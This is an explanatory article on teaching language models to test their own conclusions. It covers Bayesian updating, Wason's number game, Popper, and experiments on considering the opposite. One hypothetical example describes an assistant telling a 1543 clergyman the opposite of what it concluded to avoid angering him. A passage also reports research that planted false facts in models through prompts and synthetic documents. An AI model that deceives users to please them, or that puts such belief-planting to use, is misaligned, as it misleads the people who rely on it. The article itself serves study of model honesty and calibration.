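# Training language models to seek evidence against their own conclusions

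## What it means for a language model to look for evidence against itself

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they are the core of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. One response is to train a model to look for evidence that could overturn its own answer, and to change the answer, or its confidence in it, when it finds such evidence. People are not very good at this. They tend to seek, read or recall evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A further difficulty with language models is that they produce words of self-doubt very easily, so a reader often cannot tell from the words alone whether the model looked for evidence.

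Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a small town's public library is open on Sundays, and the library's hours page will not load.

The assistant might reply that the library is open on Sundays, "but I could be wrong". If it adds that phrase to nearly every answer, the phrase is a routine caveat. A routine caveat is a statement of doubt that appears as often when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so the reader can't use it to judge whether the answer is right.

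The model might instead reply that the library is open and then list objections. The hours may have changed recently, small towns often cut Sunday service, and there may be another town of the same name. These objections are sensible, but the model checks none of them, and its answer and confidence stay the same.

Or the assistant might start 70 per cent confident that the library is open and check the library's events calendar. The calendar would probably list a talk or a story hour on some Sunday in the next two months if the library were open, but probably not if it were closed. The calendar lists no Sunday events. The assistant replies that the library is more likely closed than open, with about a 44 per cent chance that it is open, and suggests phoning.

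To give that reply, the model had to choose a test that could count against its answer, take the result into account, change its confidence by the right amount, and report that confidence truthfully. A model can easily do some of these without the others. It can open the calendar, find no Sunday events, and still answer "open" at 70 per cent, so that it chooses a good test but doesn't use the result. Another model might respond perfectly to a calendar that the user pastes in, yet never open one unprompted. A model that drops to 44 per cent whenever a user asks "are you sure?" reaches the right figure by luck, without any evidence. A model that checks nothing and stays at 70 per cent still reports its confidence truthfully if it says 70 per cent.

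*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a write-up of work in Anthropic's safety fellowship programme, has a similar example set in 1543. A clergyman asks an imaginary assistant whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. In one version, the model concludes that Copernicus is probably right but tells the clergyman the opposite to avoid angering him. In another, it reasons that the idea is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so, which is honest but involves no weighing of evidence. Only the last version has the model weigh the astronomical observations against the Pope's authority and ask how well the theory predicts new observations. The fellows also trained models on separate aspects of truth-seeking, which overlap only partly with the four requirements above, and found that improvement on one seldom carried over to another. In about half of the tests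 on an aspect the model had not been trained on, the training had no effect or made performance worse. The fellows present this as early work, but it is a reason to measure each ability separately.

### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule fixes the right amount. Let H be the hypothesis that the library is open on Sundays and E the evidence, a calendar with no Sunday events. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the model sees the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H given the evidence. The rule is:

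P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The prior probability of the answer "open" is 0.7. Say that 30 per cent of open libraries have no Sunday events over two months, against 90 per cent of closed ones (the other 10 per cent rent out a hall). Finding no events is then three times as likely if "open" is wrong. The posterior probability of "open" is (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.48 = 0.4375. With the same prior, 10 and 30 per cent would give the same posterior as 30 and 90, because only their ratio affects the result.

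An empty calendar should therefore raise the model's estimate that the library is closed to slightly above 50%. It shouldn't make the model certain, because many open libraries schedule nothing on Sundays.

The check could instead have found a Sunday event, which has a probability of 0.7 if the library is open and 0.1 if it is closed. That would have raised the model's confidence to about 0.94. Weighted by the prior probability of each result (0.52 for finding an event and 0.48 for finding none), the two posteriors average exactly 0.7, the model's confidence before the check. So a model can look for evidence against its conclusion without expecting to lose confidence. If it could predict a drop, it should have lowered its confidence already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) uses this property to measure belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to move confidence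 further in the direction it already leaned.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tests language models against the rule that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, disconfirms it if it lowers that probability, and is irrelevant if it does neither. The study gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with different kinds of evidence, including passages in which every sentence conflicted with the correct supporting text. With these passages, GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions was 57 per cent, against 67 per cent with no passage, while its average stated confidence fell only from 85 to 83 per cent. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent and confidence rose from 74 to 93 per cent. The model was stating confidence in whatever answer it gave next, so high confidence would be partly justified if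 it simply treated the passage as true, but anyone relying on the stated confidence would still have been badly misled.

Accurate confidence on average does not guarantee good updates either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models by showing them the same evidence in different orders, which should make no material difference to their final belief. In one group of models, the model with the best Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was also the one whose stated belief depended most on which item came first.

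### How a model produces an answer, and how training changes it

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The system picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and might get "David". It adds that word to the text and runs the model again, which might give "Fincher". Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of text, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters to improve its predictions of the next token.

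This procedure has no separate step for checking the answer, so any check usually has to happen in the text the model writes. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. It can change that answer because each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a chain of thought, often a long one, before it replies.

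Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers. They had two models write five separate chains of thought about the same case, and after each chain asked several times for a probability. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which chain the model had written. A self-check can work only if the reasoning affects the answer, as it did here, but reasoning can also affect an answer without testing it. A model can find a mistake in a sum by reworking it, but it needs a tool to check a library's calendar. Surrounding software runs a search or a program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

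After the initial training on text, developers adapt the model further, mostly in two ways, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation. Developers collect prompts x with good responses y and make those responses more probable by minimising the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the response. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. It writes its own responses, a reward function r(x, y) scores them, and training raises the average score. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes fine-tuning as teaching form, and reinforcement learning against an automatic check, such as a software test, as teaching judgment.

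Developers could teach a model to check itself by fine-tuning it on transcripts in which a careful writer opens the calendar and changes her mind. The model would then learn to produce similar transcripts. Jiang and colleagues show that fine-tuning is mathematically a special case of reinforcement learning in which only an exact match with the demonstration earns a reward. The model therefore earns nothing for an equally good check that the writer did not think of, and training also reinforces any empty phrases she used. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, avoids this problem. It favours opening the calendar wherever doing so leads to more correct answers. But it gives the model no extra credit for reporting 44 per cent when a bare "closed" would score just as well.

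### What "belief" and "genuine" mean

"Belief" and "confidence" normally describe people, so applying them to a language model requires a working definition, here based on behaviour. A model holds a belief with a given degree of confidence to the extent that this one degree of confidence explains what it writes and does across many different conditions. This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious. It is close to the philosophical view called interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises roughly as saying that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

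Whether models meet that standard is partly an empirical question, which Smolin and Wilder tested. They gave models 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. From some of the responses to each case, they inferred a single number and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. With the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full inference. Weaker models did much worse, and often acted only at higher confidence when the same decision was presented as a bet. Because these were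 all one-off decisions, the results do not show that a model's confidence would hold steady through a long argument.

A single statement can mislead. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350), and tested how deeply the model believed them. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact under scrutiny and challenge, and whether probes of its internal states showed the fact represented like a true one. When they planted a fact with a persuasive prompt, the model would use it in tasks such as programming an oven, but often gave it up in a debate. When they trained the model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, most facts survived the debate too. Even then, the model could be inconsistent. One model trained on documents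 stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

"Genuine" has the same behavioural sense. A doubt or a change of mind is genuine to the extent that it depends on the evidence and shows up across varied conditions: when nobody has asked for it, when the wording changes, and when the model has to act rather than just talk. The standard that Slocum and colleagues use only partly applies here, because it counts resistance to challenge in a belief's favour, so a false belief that survives every argument does very well on it. For self-correction, the model's response should depend on what the challenge contains. If the model said the library was open, an empty calendar should shift its view much more than a user who merely repeats that the library is closed.

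### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to treat a language model as having beliefs it could test. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a language model by itself only predicts sequences of words. When asked who first walked on the Moon, it predicts which words are likely to come next. It arrives at "Neil Armstrong" in the same way as it arrives at "the Shire" when asked where Frodo Baggins went home to, although one answer is about the world and the other is about a novel. In his view, the model contains knowledge without believing anything, as an encyclopedia does. He argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. He grants that talk of belief is more compelling for a whole system that looks things up,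 but urges caution even there because such systems are so unlike people.

Others ask whether a model's internal states count as beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that these states represent the world but raises the worry that none of them meets the minimum requirements for a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more favourable, arguing in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* that models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have real degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to describe how a model behaves while leaving open whether it has real beliefs.

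Most of this subject can be studied without settling whether models have beliefs. An observer can see whether the model opened the calendar. The observer can also run the same model with and without Sunday events in the calendar, compare the two answers, and use Bayes' rule to work out how much they should differ. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Such experiments also test whether a model updates on evidence, which is Shanahan's own condition for belief.

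Truthful reporting is the hard case because the model must have a confidence to report. Keeling and Street describe three ways to measure a model's confidence: ask for it, put the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to the word "True". They doubt that any of these reliably tracks a real inner confidence. The count, for instance, depends partly on sampling settings that the user chooses. They also discuss earlier researchers' worry that a model could state well-calibrated probabilities, ones that match how often it is right, merely by imitating a person who does. A weaker test, based on the behavioural sense of belief, is whether the model's stated confidence agrees with its other behaviour. This test doesn't require an inner confidence. Suppose the assistant puts the probability of Sunday opening at 44 per cent. If it is told to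 maximise its expected winnings and then accepts a bet on Sunday opening that is profitable on average only when the probability is above 80 per cent, its report and behaviour don't match, and a user can detect this without settling what a belief is.

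## Which tests can show that a conclusion is wrong

In the library example, the assistant opened the events calendar because what it found there could count against its answer. Much of the research on how people choose such tests goes back to a number game from 1960, and researchers now play versions of it with language models. Later work on the game shows that the advice to look for evidence against one's own view is only partly right, though people often cite the game to support it.

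### Wason's number game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), each with a reason for choosing it, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. After a wrong announcement, they carried on until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

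The rule was any three numbers in rising order. Most students guessed a more specific rule, such as "numbers rising by two", and tried triples like 8-10-12. These fit the real rule too, so the students kept hearing "yes" and became confident in a wrong rule. One student, who later gave up after 45 minutes, tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, then announced that the rule was adding two because the numbers could "hardly have any other connection".

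Six of the 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Ten more were right on their second, and 21 had found the rule by the end, according to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the success rate as 21 per cent, which counts only the six who were right the first time.

Wason also checked whether each triple fit the students' written reasons, calling it compatible if it did and incompatible if it did not. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 across the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 across the 22 whose first was wrong. One student never announced a rule. Of the 22, 18 announced a rule that at least partly repeated the reason they had given for their first triple. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously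 test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific.

In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them. They used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses.

### Positive and negative tests

In a positive test, the tester tries a case that should fit the rule if their hypothesis is correct, and in a negative test, one that should not. If someone believes the rule is "even numbers rising by two", 8-10-12 is a positive test and 1-2-3 is a negative test. The label depends only on the tester's prediction, so either kind of test can get a "yes" or a "no".

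Wason's students mostly used positive tests, and many psychologists took this as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that a positive test can also prove a hypothesis wrong. Let H be the set of triples that fit the hypothesis and R the set that fit the true rule. A triple x refutes the hypothesis in two situations:

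- x is in H but not in R, so a positive test gets a "no".
- x is in R but not in H, so a negative test gets a "yes".

Whether such triples exist depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, work through the same cases for a version of the game that language models play with words. Here they are for the hypothesis "even numbers rising by two":

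| The hypothesis is... | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrower than the rule | Any rising numbers | None | 1-2-3, which fits the rule |
| broader than the rule | Even numbers rising by two, none above 100 | 200-202-204, which does not fit | None |
| overlapping with the rule | Numbers that add up to twelve | 8-10-12, which does not fit | 1-5-6, which fits |
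| disjoint from the rule | Falling numbers | Any, such as 8-10-12 | 9-5-1, which fits |
| the same as the rule | Even numbers rising by two | None | None |

Wason deliberately chose a rule so broad that most guesses would be too narrow, so positive tests could not refute them. If his rule had been "numbers that add up to twelve", which one student guessed, testing 8-10-12 would have refuted "even numbers rising by two". A sensible guess can't be disjoint from the rule in his game, because 2-4-6 fits both.

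Outside the laboratory, a tester usually doesn't know which case applies. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to advertise its products. If any visual advertising works, the manufacturer can discover its mistake only by trying something other than television. But if only prime-time television works, it has to run television commercials and see some of them fail.

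Even so, a tester can often estimate which kind of test is more likely to reveal an error. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 100 people, 50 of whom are ill. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out (a positive test) has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing an error. Examining someone it doesn't pick out (a negative test) has only about a 1 in 200 chance, because the other 50 cases are scattered among 9,900 people. In general, if the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, and these are a share p of the population, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to reveal an error, which is 99 times as likely in this example.

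Klayman and Ha argue that many real questions are like this, because people mostly ask about fairly rare things. The estimate fails in Wason's game because "even numbers rising by two" covers far fewer triples than "any rising numbers". The harm done by each kind of error also matters. With a dangerous infectious disease, a doctor may want to examine people who tested negative, even though few of them will be ill, because a missed case is so harmful.

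When the assistant checked the library calendar for what its answer predicted, that was also a positive test, in a slightly broader sense, but the result still counted against the answer.

### Measuring how informative a test is

A test is informative if some result is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival, because the result can then shift belief between them. Klayman and Ha describe experiments in which people chose interview questions to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and often picked one about what the person would do to liven up a party. This question is a positive test, but it reveals little because introverts and extroverts give similar answers.

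Expected information gain measures how informative a test is likely to be before anyone runs it. Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan, in *Active inference in concept learning*, describe it as a reasonable basis for choosing questions and experiments. It starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

U = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

The sum runs over the rival hypotheses h, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a single certain one has 0. The expected gain from a test x is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it, weighted by the probability of each result r:

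Gain(x) = U(before) − Σ P(r | x) × U(after r)

Suppose a player thinks that "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers" are equally likely, and that no other rule is possible.

- **8-10-12** fits both rules, so the answer will be "yes" whichever is true. The player still has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- **1-2-3** fits only "any rising numbers". A "yes" and a "no" are equally likely, and either one leaves a single rule. The gain is 1 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 0) = 1 bit.
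- **3-2-1** fits neither rule, so the answer will be "no" whichever is true. The gain is 0 bits.

For a player who guesses "even numbers rising by two", 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 are both negative tests, but only 1-2-3 can help. Wason made a similar point about 6-4-2, which cannot rule out a guess of "rising by two". A "no" can also be useful, since a "no" to 1-2-3 would rule out "any rising numbers" and support the player's guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that a "no" to a negative test provides no new information, which is correct if the aim is only to refute the hypothesis.

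How informative a test is depends on which rival rules the player considers. If the player adds a third equally likely rule, "evenly spaced numbers, rising or falling", then 3-2-1 fits one rule out of three, and its expected gain rises from 0 to 0.92 bits. This dependence is a serious limitation, because a player who has never thought of the true rule cannot include it in the calculation. Wason suggested a method that needs no rival rule, in which the player takes a triple that got a "yes" and changes it so that it no longer fits the player's guess. Changing 8-10-12 to 8-10-13, for example, would have exposed the error in "rising by two".

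The calculation also helps explain why positive tests so often work. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) shows that with many equally likely rules, the best triple to test fits half of them. With 32 rules, testing such a triple gains 1 bit of information, while testing one that fits only one rule gains about 0.2. But people can't keep 32 rules in mind. If most of the plausible rules cover less than half of all possible triples, a random triple will fit too few of them. Choosing a triple that fits the player's current guess brings the number of rules it fits closer to half. Positive testing is therefore close to the best strategy early on, and its advantage shrinks as the player rules out hypotheses and can consider all the rest.

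*Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011) proves a stronger result for a narrower case, in which each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. If people predict in line with Bayes' rule and test the hypothesis they think most probable, testing the event it predicts gives the highest expected information gain and the best chance of refuting it.

The same formula works when evidence is uncertain. The library assistant was initially 70 per cent confident, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Finding a Sunday event would have reduced this to 0.32 bits, and finding none increased it to 0.99. The expected gain was about 0.24 bits, so the calendar was worth checking even though it left the assistant less certain.

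It is less clear whether people choose tests by their expected information gain. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) sets out nine open challenges for the theory that they do. Expected information gain can still be used to judge tests even if that theory is wrong.

### Why counting negative tests can mislead

Suppose two players both guess that the rule is "even numbers rising by two", and the only other possibility is "any rising numbers". One player tries 3-2-1, 9-5-1 and 7-7-7. All three are incompatible with her guess, so her ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is as high as it can be, but she learns nothing because both rules exclude all three. The other player tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 1-2-3. His ratio is only one to two, but he learns which rule is correct because 1-2-3 fits only "any rising numbers".

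Wason's own figures have a further problem, because he checked each written reason against its own triple and every later one. One of his six successful students tried nine triples, and each fitted the reason she wrote beside it. She still collected incompatible triples because she kept changing her mind. Her 2-6-10, for example, clashed with "even numbers increasing in two's", which she had written one line earlier. The six successful students also tried 8 triples on average before their announcement, against 3.7 for the 22 others, so their early reasons had more later triples to clash with. The gap between 1.79 and 0.24 therefore partly reflects persistence and a variety of ideas.

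Jhaveri and colleagues use the ratio for language models but calculate it differently. They compare each triple only with the model's current guess, and add up the counts over all games before dividing, so a model's score isn't directly comparable with Wason's 1.79. They acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument, and defend the ratio by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad. This defence is reasonable for their game, but it doesn't make the ratio a general measure of how well a model tests its conclusions.

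In an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), which Klayman and Ha describe, participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful at discovering Wason's rule. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenters called rising triples "DAX" and all others "MED". Participants treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests on it, so they tried triples that didn't fit their guess about DAX.

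### The argument for seeking disconfirming evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper is the best-known source of the idea that a good test is an attempt to refute. One can set out the argument like this:

1. No number of confirming cases can prove a general claim.
2. A single failed prediction refutes it.
3. Confirming cases are easy to find for almost any theory, so they count only if the theory could have failed the test.
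4. Therefore, one should look for evidence against what one believes.

The claim about confirming cases is logically correct. Popper (1959), in *Popper's Deductivism*, an extract from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives the example that no number of white swans justifies concluding that all swans are white. Popper also denies that passing tests can make a theory probable. Bayesians disagree, because by Bayes' rule any result that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false raises the hypothesis's probability. Many questions people ask an assistant are also about particular facts, not general laws. For example, a phone call to the librarian can come close to proving that the library is open on Sundays.

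A failed prediction is less decisive than the argument suggests. Popper himself held that scientists derive predictions from a theory together with other statements they already accept, and one of those may be wrong instead. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a perfectly rational person may keep a belief after contrary evidence by blaming one of these auxiliary assumptions. In the library example, the calendar might be empty because the library lists its Sunday events on another page. Popper warned that people can always rescue a theory by adding assumptions, but that this makes the theory less scientific. Bayes' rule limits such rescues by requiring a probability for the excuse. The assistant gave a 30 per cent chance that an open library would have an empty calendar, and the evidence still lowered its confidence.

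Popper's complaint that confirmations are too easy to find holds up best. In *Science* (1957), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper thought the theory could explain any behaviour, whether a man tried to drown a child or died trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, so finding no shift would have refuted it.

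In Bayesian terms, evidence that is equally likely whether or not a theory is true should not change anyone's confidence in it. The eclipse observations were informative because few people would have expected the shift without Einstein's theory. They were also a positive test, because the astronomers looked for the shift where the theory predicted it.

Klayman and Ha point out that the advice to look for evidence against one's beliefs can mean either testing cases that one expects not to fit a hypothesis or testing wherever the hypothesis is most likely to fail. Popper's argument supports the second kind of test, but studies of the number game often counted the first.

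Looking for the most likely failure is not always best, because confirmation can also be informative. If a hypothesis seems very unlikely, a success should change one's confidence more than an expected failure would. When weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall in confidence are equal, which is why the library assistant could not expect its check to lower its confidence.

The Bayesian advice is therefore to seek informative evidence, whether it might support or contradict the conclusion. Encouraging someone to look for disconfirming evidence can still help if they habitually avoid informative tests, and Jhaveri and colleagues found that such prompts helped language models in their game. The benefit comes from the better tests, so it should disappear if the extra tests are as uninformative as 3-2-1.

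### When the search for counter-evidence is one-sided

Someone who looks hard enough for evidence against a claim will usually find some, even if the claim is true. Suppose the library assistant reads visitors' reviews. If the library is open on Sundays, each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that it is closed. If it is closed on Sundays, each has an 80 per cent chance of reporting that. Assume the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

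If the assistant picks two reviews at random and both say "closed", that result is 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely if the library is closed as if it is open. The assistant should then raise its estimate of the chance that the library is closed from 30 per cent to about 96 per cent.

But suppose the assistant searched 20 reviews for evidence against its answer and reported only two that said "closed". Even if the library is open, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least two of 20 reviews will say "closed". Someone who knows only that the search found at least two such reviews should put the chance that the library is closed at about 41 per cent. If the other 18 reviews all said "open", the library is almost certainly open. The assistant can avoid this error without changing its search by reporting how many reviews it read and what they all said.

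*How do people learn from negative evidence* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) connects what people learn from negative examples with their assumptions about how someone selected those examples. A language model that retrieves its own evidence has a record of how it searched, at least if the search is still in its context, and should take that into account.

Evidence can also be one-sided without anyone intending it. Klayman and Ha discuss a university panel that sees how its admitted students perform but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. The only mistakes it can discover are admitted students it should have rejected. If the panel responds to each one by tightening its criteria, it may end up rejecting many good applicants without being able to tell from its own records.

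## Considering the opposite: what experiments on people found

The university panel never sees half of the evidence it needs, but people who see both halves can still judge them by different standards. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better. Five years later, Lord and Lepper tested a remedy called considering the opposite, which means asking people to explain why their judgment might be wrong or to imagine the contrary result.

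### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, 24 on each side. Every student read both studies, which the researchers had invented. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result, then read a description of the methods and criticisms of them. They rated the studies, and any change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

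Supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other study. Opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. The students also reported how their support for the death penalty had changed, with a plus sign for a move in favour:

| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
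| Methods and criticisms: it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Methods and criticisms: it does not deter | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When students knew only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported shifting their views toward that result. After reading the details, supporters reported becoming more supportive even when the study found no deterrent effect, and opponents reported becoming more opposed even when it found one. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart.

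The uneven ratings are not irrational in themselves, because someone with good grounds for believing in deterrence has some reason to suspect a study that finds no deterrent effect. But even a study she doubts should normally move her belief slightly towards its finding or leave it unchanged. A move in the opposite direction is much harder to defend.

Later work suggests that such moves are rare. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar ratings and the same self-reported polarisation. These people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Comparing the groups showed that people's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Among conservatives, each study against deterrence lowered belief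 in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and among liberals, each study in favour raised it by 0.3 to 0.4. The original experiment had no such comparison because all 48 students read the same mixture.

Guess and Coppock add that no replication has found polarisation when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, say genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. The finding that people rate evidence unevenly has held up better. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that the unevenness was substantial on two controversial issues and correlated with the attitude changes people reported. So people judge evidence unevenly but mostly still respond to it, and their own reports of how they changed their minds are unreliable.

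### Considering the opposite compared with trying to be fair

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in all. One was about how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other was about how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers had some participants consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

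Telling participants to be unbiased is a good comparison because it makes what the experimenter hopes to see more obvious. If participants had only been trying to please, that instruction should have worked at least as well as considering the opposite. It probably did little because people who judge a study harshly already think they are being fair. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. For example, a supporter of the death penalty can ask whether she would have objected to the same methods if the study had come out her way.

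### Listing reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already tried a similar technique on overconfidence. In the earlier research they review, people were right only about 75 per cent of the time when they were 90 per cent sure of an answer, and about 80 per cent of the time when they were completely certain.

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions with two options each, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For another ten questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before answering. Listing reasons markedly improved their calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). The overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers they were at least 90 per cent sure of.

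In the second experiment, 200 new volunteers chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then gave a probability. Those who wrote the best reason for their answer were no better calibrated than usual, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Those who wrote the best reason against it improved significantly, though less than the people in the first experiment who had listed all their reasons. Writing one reason of each kind had a slight effect that wasn't statistically significant. The objections in that group often just qualified the supporting reason. For example, someone might write that the library is probably open because most are, though some aren't.

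People found objections hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 participants to write only contradicting reasons, but excluded 11 of them for writing only or mostly supporting ones. The improvement remained significant when the researchers included those 11.

A further analysis of the first experiment makes the improvement harder to interpret. Koriat and colleagues compared participants' confidence with their ratings of how strong each reason was. Confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and 0.00 with the total strength of the reasons against it. People who had written down a strong objection to their answer were, on average, as confident as people who had written a weak one.

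Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections lowers people's confidence in all their answers, while they still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. A general drop is enough to help an overconfident person. If she says she is 90 per cent sure of each answer and is right 75 per cent of the time, her average Brier score is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. If she says 75 per cent every time, her score improves to 0.1875, although she has learned nothing about which answers are wrong.

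In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein worry that the few techniques that had reduced overconfidence may have hinted to people how to adjust their stated confidence without giving them a better sense of what they knew. Koriat and colleagues describe an earlier training programme that fits this worry. It gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, however, people who wrote objections also got slightly more answers right, which a drop in confidence alone cannot explain.

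Other training seems to have had wider effects. Sellier and colleagues (2019) report that games designed to reduce bias improved people's decisions in a later business case. Their analysis of the written answers suggests that people decided better because they relied less on confirmatory testing. The games gave players personal feedback and practice on several kinds of problem, so the benefit is hard to attribute to any single technique.

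### The knowledge a first judgment leaves unused

The usual explanation for why considering the opposite works is that people make a first judgment without using everything they know. Someone who thinks the Sabines were Roman searches her memory for things that fit Rome, and may stop when she finds one. She may also know something that points to India, but she has had no reason to recall it. Asking her for a reason against her answer changes what she searches for. This explains why writing an extra supporting reason doesn't help, and why effort alone isn't enough, since people who wrote a reason of each kind did more work than people who wrote only an objection, but benefited less.

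Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found support for this explanation in research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. They argue that the number makes knowledge consistent with it easier to recall. When experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against the number, it had less influence on them.

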